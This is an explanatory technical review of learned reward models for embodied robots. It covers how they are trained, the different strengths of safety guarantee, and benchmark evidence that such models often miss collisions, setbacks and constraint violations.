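# Reward models for safety-relevant planning in embodied robots: what they can and cannot guarantee

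## What a robot's reward model does and what a safety guarantee is

A robot reward model is a learned program that scores a robot's behaviour, usually from camera images and a written instruction. Engineers use the scores to train robots, to choose between candidate actions and to decide when a robot should stop. A safety guarantee, by contrast, is a statement that a particular harm will not happen, or will happen at no more than a stated rate, provided certain assumptions hold. Developers of general-purpose robots increasingly rely on learned scores, so it matters whether those scores can guarantee safety.

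### One task and its vocabulary

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to carry a full pot of soup to the table, past a bowl on the counter and a person working next to it. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including where the arm, pot, bowl and person are, how fast each is moving, and how the soup is sloshing. The robot has only observations of the state, mostly camera images. An action is a command to the motors for the next fraction of a second, and the policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Many robots also have a planner, which compares possible actions or sequences of actions before the robot carries any of them out. For example, it might compare passing the bowl on the left with waiting until the person has stepped away. A rollout is one complete recorded execution, from lifting the pot to setting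 it down or dropping it.

The reward is a number for each step of the rollout, and the return is the sum of those numbers. Suppose the robot gains one point for every tenth of the route it completes and loses two for bumping the bowl. A straight run that bumps the bowl and reaches the table has a return of 8. A careful run that goes the long way round and is only seven tenths of the way there when time runs out has a return of 7. The person who chose these numbers may have meant that the robot should never touch the bowl, but a collision only cancels the points for two tenths of the route. A constraint, by contrast, is a condition that the robot's behaviour must satisfy however much reward breaking it would bring.

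### From images to scores

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define a reward model for robots as a map

$$R_\theta(o_{1:T};\,c) \rightarrow r_{1:T}$$

where $o_{1:T}$ is the sequence of observations in a rollout of $T$ steps, $c$ is the instruction, $r_{1:T}$ is one score per step, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The scores can cover progress, the quality of the execution and safety, all in one figure.

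A reward model's output can mean different things. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and find that "reward" can refer to success probabilities, completion percentages, preferences between two executions or forecasts of future return. An output of 0.8 might mean that the task is probably done, or that the robot has moved a pot four fifths of the way to the table, but neither means that the robot's behavior is probably safe.

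A learned model that takes any video and any instruction and returns a score at every step is useful mostly because it saves labour. An engineer can write the reward for a single task by hand. Liang and colleagues describe the usual recipe for putting a bowl on a plate, which combines a distance to the target with a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. But someone has to devise a new recipe, and a new way of measuring the distance, for every task, which is impractical for a robot that is supposed to do anything a household asks. Human judges could score the rollouts instead, but they are slow and expensive. The physical world also lacks the easy checks that exist for mathematics and code, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour. One has to infer success from imperfect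 sensors, each trial takes up time on a real robot, and the verdict often has to come before the task is over, since a single wrong action can damage the hardware.

### Training, choosing and stopping

In reinforcement learning, the procedure that improves a policy by trial and error, the reward model supplies the objective. Training searches for the policy parameters $\phi$ that make the expected score of the resulting rollouts as high as possible:

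$$\phi^{*} = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{o_{1:T}\sim \pi_\phi}\big[R_\theta(o_{1:T};\,c)\big]$$

Whatever the model rewards, the policy learns to do more of.

The reward model can also work as a chooser while the policy stays as it is. The policy proposes $K$ candidate action sequences $a^1,\dots,a^K$, each covering the next $H$ steps, and the robot carries out the one with the highest expected score:

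$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a^{i}\in\{a^{1},\dots,a^{K}\}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(o_{t:t+H};\,c)\;\big|\;o_t,\,a^{i}\big]$$

The robot has to choose before the images $o_{t:t+H}$ exist, so they must be predicted, and any errors in the prediction carry over into the choice. The formula also always returns one of the $K$ candidates. If every candidate would tip the pot over the person, the robot still carries out the highest-scoring one, unless someone has added a rule for refusing.

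A reward model used as a monitor runs alongside the policy and stops the robot or calls for help when its score is low or, if the score predicts failure, when it is high. Liang and colleagues describe SAFE, a detector that computes a running failure score from the policy's internal signals and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold is set using successful rollouts. These rollouts make it possible to control the rate of false alarms, but they provide no information about how many failures the detector misses.

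One model can fill several of these roles. *Robometer* (2026) uses a single reward model for reinforcement learning, filtering training data and detecting failures, and in one of its experiments the robot's success rate rose from 20% to 70%. So the scores carry useful information about tasks. Choosing among candidates only requires ranking them correctly, while stopping requires a score that drops as soon as something goes wrong. Liang and colleagues consider training the most demanding role, because the policy optimises against the score and will drift towards whatever behaviour the model overrates.

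Tian and colleagues give an example similar to the pot example. They told a two-armed robot to lift a lid and "carefully put it on the table without colliding with the bowl". The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models tested kept assigning high scores, apparently because the hands had reached the lid and the lid was nearing the table. If those scores had been used for training, they would have reinforced the collision. If they had been used to choose between attempts, they could have favored this one over a slower attempt without a collision. A monitor based on them would not have flagged the collision.

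### Safety of the task and safety of the motion

The instruction in the lid experiment mentioned the bowl, but much of what makes behaviour safe is left out of instructions. Task-level safety concerns what the robot does, in which order and to which object, such as turning off the burner before leaving the stove, taking the pot and not the pan of hot oil, and setting the pot down out of a toddler's reach. Motion-level safety concerns speed, force and distance, such as how close the pot may come to the person and how hard the arm may accelerate without spilling the soup.

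*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes physical from semantic safety. Physical safety means avoiding a set of physical states, a definition clear enough that control engineers have built methods on it for decades. Semantic safety depends on what things are and what people do with them. Examples of semantic failures include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. No list could cover all such cases, and nobody knows how to write down a state space that would contain them. The paper treats the two kinds of safety as ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, judgements depend more on context and harm takes longer to occur. A robot arm can lay the blanket down gently, for example, but the act is dangerous because of the heater underneath, and the fire starts later.

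This division explains much of the appeal of reward models for safety. Formal methods handle motion well because distance has a formula, but they are weak on the task, which has no such formula. A network trained on a broad range of images and text might help with the task, though it could be inadequate for motion, where a few centimetres or newtons decide the outcome. Many designs therefore use a high-level planner for the semantic constraints and a low-level controller for the physical ones. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches of representation or timing between the layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. For example, a planner might route the pot behind the person based on where the person stood two seconds ago.

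### Harm that has happened and harm that can no longer be avoided

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as when the soup is on the person or the car is touching the wall. The unsafe set contains all of these states, plus every state from which failure can no longer be avoided.

A braking car shows the difference. On a level road its braking distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu = 0.7$, a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop. If there is a wall 10 metres ahead and no room to steer round it, the car is in the unsafe set, even though it has hit nothing and may be working perfectly. At 30 km/h it would need only about 5 metres and would be outside the unsafe set. But if the road is icy and $\mu$ falls to 0.25, the car needs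 about 14 metres even at 30 km/h, so it is in the unsafe set again.

So the unsafe set depends on speed, brakes and road as well as on where the wall is. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the general definition (the "backward reachable tube" of the title is another name for the unsafe set). A state $s_0$ is safe if some way of controlling the robot keeps it out of the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ for ever, against every disturbance that the analysis allows for:

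$$\text{Safe} = \{\, s_0 : \text{some } \pi \text{ keeps } x_{\pi,w}(t) \text{ outside } \mathcal{F} \text{ for every } w \text{ and every time } t \,\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the control policy, $w$ is the disturbance (a gust of wind, a slippery patch) and $x_{\pi,w}(t)$ is the robot's state at time $t$ after starting from $s_0$. All other states make up the unsafe set. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) summarises the standard procedure. An expert specifies only the failure set, and the computation yields the unsafe set and a best-effort policy for staying out of it. A safety filter uses both to replace an action that would lead into the unsafe set with the nearest one that would not.

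Anyone labelling training data must decide which of the two sets the labels describe. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, found that earlier work on learned safety boundaries labelled states by geometry, counting any state outside an obstacle as safe. For a simulated racing car, they called a state safe only if at least one emergency manoeuvre within the actuators' limits could still avoid the crash, a stricter test that relabels more states as unsafe as speed increases.

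This difficulty is worse for reward models because their input is images. A single photograph of the car 10 metres from the wall looks much the same at 30 km/h as at 50. A video shows the speed but may not show the ice. In the pot example, a reward model whose score drops when soup hits the floor can detect the failure set. That is enough for sorting rollouts afterwards but too late for a monitor, which would have to react while the wrist can still right the pot. Even then, stopping the arm dead may be the wrong reaction, because the soup keeps moving.

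### Four strengths of claim

People call a robot "safe" on the strength of very different claims. Four of them, from strongest to weakest, form a scale:

| Claim | What it promises | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | No run ever breaks the constraint, as long as the stated assumptions hold | $c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0$ at every step $k$ |
| Bounded probability | The chance that a run breaks the constraint at any point is at most $\delta$ | $P(s_k\in\mathcal{F}\text{ for some }k)\le\delta$ |
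| Bounded average cost | The total safety cost of a run, averaged over runs, stays within a budget $d$ | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k c_k\big]\le d$ |
| Test-set result | The robot did well on the runs that testers tried | $m$ violations in $N$ runs |

In the top row, $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the action and $w_k$ the random disturbance at step $k$. The function $c$ is positive exactly when the constraint is broken. In the third row, $c_k$ is the safety cost at step $k$.

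The formula for "no violation" comes from *Safe Learning in Robotics* by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), who distinguish three levels of safety: guaranteed, satisfied with a given probability, and encouraged. They put the average-cost bound in the lowest level, with penalties that merely discourage violations. They also insist that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. A valid proof that the car always stops in time if $\mu$ is at least 0.7 guarantees nothing on ice, where $\mu$ is lower. Wan and colleagues make the same point about formal checks, which depend on having the right criterion, state estimate and dynamics model. If a camera network locates the person, and the only evidence for that network is a test set, then the claim that the pot never comes near the person is no stronger than the test set, regardless of what has been proved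 about the distances the controller keeps.

The probability bound in Brunke and colleagues applies to each time step, whereas the one in the table covers the whole run. If a robot satisfies its constraint with probability 0.999 at every step, and violations are independent across steps, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of containing at least one violation.

Researchers who train policies under constraints usually aim to bound the average cost (the formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process), which is different from bounding the probability of a violation. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step the pot spends too close to the person. One robot comes too close for a single step in every run, and another does so for a hundred steps in one run out of a hundred. Both average one unsafe step per run, but the first violates the constraint in every run and the second in 1%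 of them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that the probability of any violation is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per run therefore ensures that at most 1% of runs contain a violation, but a limit of 25 tells us nothing about that probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The probability and the expected number are equal when a failure can occur only once per run, for instance because it ends the run, and a proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) relies on this.

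Test-set results are the most common evidence and often the only kind available. In Vamsi and colleagues' racing simulation, the planner alone had unsafe runs on 12 of 200 track layouts not used in training, and adding their filter reduced that number to 0. This is a real improvement, but the filtered system could still have a modest failure rate, since a car that crashes in 1% of runs has about a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without a crash. The result also applies only to layouts like those in the test.

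A single project can support safety claims of different strengths. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend a training method from average-cost limits to probability limits, which they note are not equivalent. They prove that, with high probability, the policy exceeds its limit during training by at most a margin that shrinks as the estimates become less biased and the number of rollouts grows. They also trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone and ran them on the hardware. By their own account, some of the proof's assumptions do not hold in the version they used for those experiments, so the evidence for the humanoid's safety is its behavior in the trials.

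## How robot reward models are trained

Each training example for a reward model consists of a video, an instruction and a label, and training adjusts the model until its output matches the label. If two videos have the same label, training does not teach the model to distinguish them. We can therefore test any labeling method by checking whether it gives different labels to two runs that both carry a pot to the table, when one of them bumps a bowl on the way. Most of the methods below give both runs the same label.

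### Five kinds of output

Liang and colleagues sort their 114 methods by what each method's output indicates. The last column of the table shows how the bowl test applies to each kind.

| Output | Question | Methods | Does bumping the bowl change the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 12 | Only if the definition of success mentions the bowl |
| Absolute progress | How far along is the task? | 29 | No, as long as the pot gets closer to the table |
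| Relative preference | Which of two executions is better? | 23 | Only if whoever compares them cares about the bowl |
| Temporal value | How much of the stage, the time or the future reward is left? | 26 | Only if the bump costs time or later reward |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | 24 | Depends on the parts |

Temporal value can even penalize caution. RynnValue, the survey's example, predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. A robot that waits for the person to step away needs more time than one that squeezes past, so it is rated worse.

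Progress is the most common output, partly because a success-or-failure label at the end of a task shows only whether the robot finished. As Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, it doesn't show whether the robot's current movement is helping, doing nothing or undoing earlier work. Progress labels also take almost no work to produce, because frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$.

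### Progress by the clock

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a small network on such labels. They use about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus some 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. The first part of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t};c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_\theta(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t};c)^2$$

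The first sum pulls the score towards the fraction of the video that has elapsed. The second pulls the score of a video of some other task, $o^{\text{other}}$, under instruction $c$ towards zero.

A model trained on this loss alone would see only competent behaviour and might score a clumsy robot highly. ReWiND therefore plays a video forward to a random frame $i$ and then backward for $k$ frames:

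$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t};c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R_\theta([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}];c)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

If a ten-frame video turns round at frame 6 and runs back for three frames, the targets climb from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. (A condensed version of the loss in Tian and colleagues puts a zero on all synthetic negatives, but the original reserves zero for videos of the wrong task.)

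Zhang and colleagues assume that their demonstrations are successful and high-quality. If a demonstrator nudges the bowl at frame 6 and carries on, the target for frame 7 is still 0.7.

### Asking a general model

A vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text, can score progress on a task without any robot training. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use one this way in Generative Value Learning (GVL), the method described in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. They give 30 frames of a video to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and ask what percentage of the task is complete in each. Such models tend to return steadily rising numbers when the frames are in order, whatever happens in the video, so GVL shuffles them. It still identifies the first frame, because many videos would look just as plausible backwards. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025)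 reproduces, includes a warning that the robot's skill is unknown and an instruction to give a negative percentage if a frame shows less progress than the first one.

General pretraining probably covers many examples of scalds and broken crockery, so GVL can draw on knowledge about harm that ReWiND lacks. But the model is prompted to estimate task completion, and scalding someone while carrying a pot to the table does not reduce progress on the task. Shuffling the frames also removes most of the evidence about motion, such as how fast the arm was moving when it passed the person.

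### Comparing before and after

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a vision-language model to estimate the progress between two moments of a task. Human annotators first mark the key moments in each demonstration, such as the grasp and the release. Each segment between two marks then gets an equal share of the progress scale. This improves on measuring progress by elapsed time, which gives slower segments a larger share.

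Let $\Phi$ be progress on this scale, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. The label for a pair of states $p$ (before) and $q$ (after) is a "hop":

$$H(p,q)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} & \text{if progress rises}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{\Phi(p)} & \text{if progress falls}\end{cases}$$

If progress rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the robot has covered half the remaining distance, so the hop is +0.5. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the robot has lost half its progress, so the hop is −0.5. This scaling keeps progress between 0 and 1 when predicted hops are chained. Errors still build up along the chain, so the system averages three estimates, made from the previous state, the start and the goal. The training set has 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video, and training minimises the squared error between predicted and true hops.

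Comparing images from before and after an action misses what happened in between. For example, a robot can swing a pot past a person's face between two images that both look fine. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds frames from earlier in the run and from between the two moments, partly because of hidden contact.

### Grading the whole run

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give each whole video a single grade from 1 to 5. In their simulations, policies trained faster on a learned progress score than on a learned verdict of success or failure, and people find five grades easier to apply consistently than a continuous scale. Grade 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 2 means a small but insufficient change, and 3 means good progress that still violates major requirements. A run gets 4 if it misses a single minor requirement and 5 if it meets every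 requirement. The team fine-tuned vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 45,072 graded examples and kept the versions whose grades had the smallest average error on held-out videos.

Every line of this rubric describes the final state, so a run loses no points if the pot bumps a bowl and leaves it standing. If the bowl breaks, the run loses points only if the grader treats an intact bowl as a requirement. If the grader considers that requirement minor, the run still gets 4 out of 5.

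### Learning from comparisons

People who cannot say whether a run deserves 0.6 or 0.7 can often say which of two runs is better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each execution a utility $u$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $A$ to $B$ at

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

Equal utilities give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises $-\log P$ of the choices that judges actually made.

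Only differences matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every utility changes no prediction, so no particular value separates safe from unsafe.

The formula also puts safety on the same scale as everything else. Suppose utilities add up, and avoiding the bowl is worth 2 while reaching the table is worth 3. The model then predicts that, about 73% of the time, judges will prefer a run that hits the bowl and reaches the table over one that avoids the bowl but stops short. Making safety a strict constraint would require an infinite difference in utility between safe and unsafe runs. If judges always chose the safe run, training would widen the difference, but its final size would depend on when training stopped.

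*Robometer* combines comparisons with progress. One vision-language model has three output heads, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\log P(\text{the preferred video wins})$$

The progress head sorts each frame into one of ten bins, with $t/T$ as the target on expert videos. The success head's target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for all others. The preference head is a classifier that takes both videos as input and outputs a probability directly, rather than computing a difference of utilities as Bradley–Terry does.

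A program, rather than human judges, generates Robometer's comparisons from the data using three rules: an expert run ranks above a failed one (or more progress above less), a video that fits the instruction ranks above a video of another task, and forward playback ranks above a rewound version. This lets the model learn from failed runs that nobody has scored, which is valuable in a collection of over a million trajectories. But none of the rules ranks runs by safety. If a robot stops because a person has stepped in its way, the dataset may list the run as a failure, and it then ranks below any expert demonstration of the same task, including one in which the robot bumped a bowl.

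Training samples eight frames from every video so that the preference head cannot use length as a cue. In a 40-second run, the frames are nearly six seconds apart, so a brief touch will usually fall between them.

### Where the bad examples come from

All of these designs need examples of bad behaviour, and real ones are scarce. Tian and colleagues say this is because collecting failures takes robot time and risks damaging hardware, and because developers who train robots by imitation want expert demonstrations and usually filter failures out. Most negative examples are therefore made by altering successful ones.

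Training on **rewound video** teaches a reward model to lower its score when the robot undoes its progress. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a video that plays until a hand closes on a cup, then reverses, so the robot appears to grasp the cup and drop it. But rewinding imitates accidents poorly because, as Liang and colleagues note, a real drop runs forward in time. Every frame also comes from a successful run, so the rewound video can't show an object falling over or soup spilling if that didn't happen in the original.

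Lee and colleagues make **clipped episodes** by cutting successful videos at several points before the task is finished, and a vision-language model checks that the lower grade fits. The clips teach the reward model to recognize unfinished tasks, but they can't teach it that stopping is sometimes right. They may teach it the opposite, because a clipped video looks just like one of a robot that halted in time to avoid someone.

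**Swapped instructions** keep the video and change the text. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a robot puts a pepper into a pot on the stove. The video earns partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. Such examples directly train the model to penalize wrong-object failures, in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object, and wrong tasks generally. But the motion is still an expert's, so the examples contain nothing about speed, force or distance.

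Xu and colleagues instead edit frames of successful runs to show an empty grasp, a gripper that fails to release, the wrong object or a replaced target, and they give the edited frames negative progress scores. A frame with the wrong object scores −0.3 if it comes 30% of the way through the task and −0.9 at 90%. They also make harmless edits, such as changing the background, and keep the original labels so that the model doesn't score a frame as a failure just because it looks unfamiliar. They say the negative score is not a probability of failure. It doesn't measure harm either, because its size depends only on how late in the task the frame comes.

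**Simulated failures** can include the accidents that altered successes lack. *DenseReward* (2026) uses 27,000 simulated episodes, including collisions, missed grasps, drops and recoveries. But an accident in the video is useful only if the label reflects it. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) inserts bursts of random actions into simulated demonstrations and computes progress from the gripper's distance to the target object and that object's distance to its goal. If the arm knocks a different object, such as a bowl, off the counter, the fall doesn't affect the label.

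Two datasets from November 2026 separate safety from task success. *SafeCasa* (2026) contains all four combinations of safe or unsafe with success or failure. It produces drops by moving the gripper-opening command earlier, and collisions by placing an obstacle in the arm's path. It also includes runs that avoid the obstacle and runs that fail harmlessly. *WAtcher* (2026) labels a planned action as risky if it leads to a harmful contact, a drop or a breach of motion limits, and does not count task failure by itself as a hazard. In one experiment, *WAtcher* ran two fixed command sequences in 20 layouts of each of four simulated scenes, and 79 of the 160 runs made contact. The same movement was safe in some layouts and hazardous in others, so the label has to come from the actual scene.

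These labels pass the bowl test, but they cover only the hazards that someone thought to include. A model may also learn to recognize artifacts of the simulation, such as a gripper that always opens the same way, instead of the danger.

**Natural failures** come from robots that were trying to do the task. RoboReward includes runs from RoboArena, where human evaluators compare robot policies on real tasks and score each run from 0 to 100. These runs contain subtle faults that synthetic examples miss, such as an unstable grasp or a careless contact. The evaluators also explain some of their judgements in writing, but RoboReward keeps only the score, converted to a grade, so a run marked down for hitting a glass and one marked down for stopping short can both get a 3. Because researchers avoid endangering people to collect data, natural failures are likely to be rarest where the harm would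 be worst.

When Lee and colleagues removed all the synthetic negatives from training, the 4-billion-parameter model's average error on the full benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. Removing only the clipped videos raised it to 1.075. On the natural RoboArena runs, the synthetic negatives made almost no difference (the error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Much of the full benchmark consists of clipped videos and swapped instructions, so the large gain mostly shows that a model learns the kinds of failure it trains on, and is weak evidence that synthetic negatives help with accidents.

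### Later means better

Most of these labels are based on the order of events in successful videos. ReWiND and Robometer use $t/T$ directly, GVL defines the ideal score for an expert video as $t/T$, and SOLE-R1 uses time order for real footage, where it cannot measure distances. Robo-Dopamine uses human-marked steps instead, but still treats later frames within each step as better.

The assumption produces inconsistent labels even when every demonstration is safe. Suppose one demonstrator carries the pot to the table in 10 seconds, and another waits 10 seconds for the person to move and then does the same. The pot still standing on the stove is labelled 0.5 at 10 seconds in the second video, but close to 0 at the start of the first. Neither label measures whether waiting was the right decision. Some newer methods weaken the assumption by using labels that stall or fall when frames repeat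 or reverse, or by having people mark the points where a robot had to try again. The usual test does not expose the problem because it measures how well scores follow the order of frames in expert videos, so a score based only on elapsed time would pass perfectly.

If a robot scalds someone while carrying a hot pot to the table, the run has permanently broken the safety constraint, however well it ends. A label based on time still gives the frame after the scald a higher target than the frame before it, and gives the last frame a 1 if the pot reaches the table.

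## How well reward models notice unsafe behaviour

Training labels rarely record harm, but a reward model might still respond to it, either because of its pretraining or because accidents often cause visible setbacks that should lower a progress score. Researchers test this by running trained reward models on stored videos that people have judged. No policy is learning from the scores, so the videos show ordinary mistakes but none that a robot has learned to make because they score highly.

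### Agreement with human rankings

Tian and colleagues tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which they ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of Gemini. The videos came from RoboArena, whose evaluators score each run without knowing which policy produced it. The test covers 723 tasks with two to six runs each. For every pair of runs with different human scores, the team added up the model's per-step scores $\hat r_t$ and checked whether the totals put the two runs in the same order:

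$$\hat y=\sum_t \hat r_t,\qquad A=\frac{\text{pairs that model and person order the same way}}{\text{pairs with different human scores}}$$

Random guessing gives an accuracy $A$ of 0.5. The three models reached 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, but only the low to mid 0.6s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they reached 0.52 to 0.62.

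These figures reflect everything the evaluators cared about, which in many pairs was probably whether the robot did the task at all, so they don't give a rate of missed hazards. Small differences between the models mean little on the harder tasks, since the test has only 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks. Adding up the scores for each step may also cause some of the errors, because slow runs have more steps.

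The evidence about safety comes from individual videos. In the lid experiment, the collision was in plain view, but all three scores kept rising during it. In another video, a robot spills some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the ReWiND and GVL scores rise during the spill.

GVL's prompt did cover safety. It addressed the model as a "safety-aware evaluator" and allowed a score of 0 for a clear safety violation. But it also presented the frames in random order and asked the model to judge each one separately. A frame from just after the collision shows a lid close to the table, which on its own deserves a high score. A model that judges frames separately cannot lower the scores of later frames because of an earlier violation.

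### Detecting setbacks

In November 2026 Liang and colleagues published a larger test, RRM-Bench-1K, with 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. Annotators marked which conditions of the task held at each moment, so the label rises when a robot puts a book on a shelf and falls if the robot then knocks the book off. The team ran 27 evaluators on the videos: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models and a model that chooses among fixed answers.

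Part of the benchmark consists of four "contrast suites". Each one compares videos that look alike in a way that could mislead a reward model:

| Suite | What the videos share | What should change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | A motion that looks right, such as wiping | Whether the stain is gone |
| Constraints | A competent grasp, carry and release | Whether the object, destination and order are correct |
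| Persistence | A condition that the robot achieved | Whether the condition still holds |
| Visibility | Usually the same execution | Whether the camera shows enough to judge it |

To measure how well the evaluators detect lost progress, the team compared the video at one-second intervals and kept the 17,381 intervals in which the label changed. The label fell in 1,702 of them. Precision $P$ is the share of reported setbacks that were real, recall $R$ is the share of real setbacks that the evaluator reported, and $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$ combines the two. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from these counts.

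| Evaluator (one camera) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given two frames at a time | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| GVL, using Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 |
| Robometer | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3-billion-parameter version | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.202 |
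| RoboReward, 4-billion-parameter version | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| A program that always answers "setback" | 0.098 | 1.000 | 0.178 |

At its best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right about three quarters of the setbacks it reported, but it missed three quarters of those that happened. Comparing two frames at a time caught more setbacks but produced two false reports for every true one. Several specialised models scored little better than the program that always answers "setback", and RoboReward scored worse, because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. A monitor on a working robot would have even lower precision, because it would also have to watch all the seconds in which nothing changes, which can only add false alarms.

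RoboReward's scores had a correlation of 0.807 with elapsed time on the usual frame-order test, among the highest of the specialised models. A good result on this test is not evidence that a model notices when things go wrong.

In one video, a robot that should be putting books back knocks over the shelf. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this run, and five of the scores dropped to 0.05 or below. VLAC-Cut, the specialised model with the best F1 in the table, gave a higher score at the end of the run than before the shelf fell.

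A setback in this benchmark is lost progress on the task, which is not the same as harm. About nine tenths of the falling labels mark the end of a failed attempt or follow a drop or a failed release. Bumping a bowl on the way lowers the label only if the task has a condition about the bowl. The table therefore does not directly measure how well evaluators detect bumps, but an evaluator that misses a toppled shelf is unlikely to detect subtler contact reliably.

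### Competent work that breaks a constraint

In the runs in the constraints suite, the robot takes the wrong object, puts it in the wrong place, leaves out one of several objects or ignores a required order. It may still grasp, carry and release objects competently, and little in the run looks like an accident. A reward model should score such a run lower than one that follows the instruction.

This was the hardest suite for scores that change over time. Liang and colleagues averaged the F1 for progress and the F1 for setbacks, and 19 of 26 evaluators scored lower than a program that always answers "progress". A 27th evaluator isn't in this comparison because it needs several cameras. The best F1 for setbacks was 0.229, and no general model that watched the whole video exceeded 0.114.

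How well the evaluators detected a setback depended heavily on its cause. An evaluator that reported setbacks at random would catch every kind equally often, so Liang and colleagues compared each evaluator's catch rate for each kind with its overall rate of reporting setbacks. For drops and failed releases, the general models' catch rates were 10 to 36 percentage points above their overall rates. For placements at a wrong destination, they were at most 4 points above, which is close to random. Robometer did better, at 19 points above, but no specialised model caught more than half of the wrong placements. There were only 54 wrong placements, so the exact percentages for them are uncertain.

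In one of the videos, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still rises to full progress. Many violations of task-level safety also look like successful completion. A pot of boiling soup placed within a toddler's reach looks like a finished job, unlike a dropped pot, which looks like an accident. To detect the danger, the model has to check the pot's position against a rule about where it may be. The benchmark's instruction at least specifies the right basket, whereas household instructions seldom mention that a toddler is present.

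### When the camera misses the decisive moment

The visibility suite tests how well reward models score videos that do not show all the evidence they need. Liang and colleagues labelled every camera view by whether it shows enough to judge the task. Of the 1,117 videos, 402 show only part of the evidence or none. The team then compared scores for the same moments from better and worse views. The worse view lowered the average F1 of 24 of the 26 evaluators, in some cases by almost 0.13.

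A successful run can get a low score when the camera misses a key step. In one run, the robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and doesn't show the bottle opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. An operator who sees only the 0.04 can't tell whether the robot failed or the camera was pointing the wrong way.

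The opposite error, reporting progress that the video doesn't show, is worse for safety. Six of the seven general models compared pairs of frames from 22 videos in which the camera showed nothing of the task, and they reported progress in 55% to 99% of cases.

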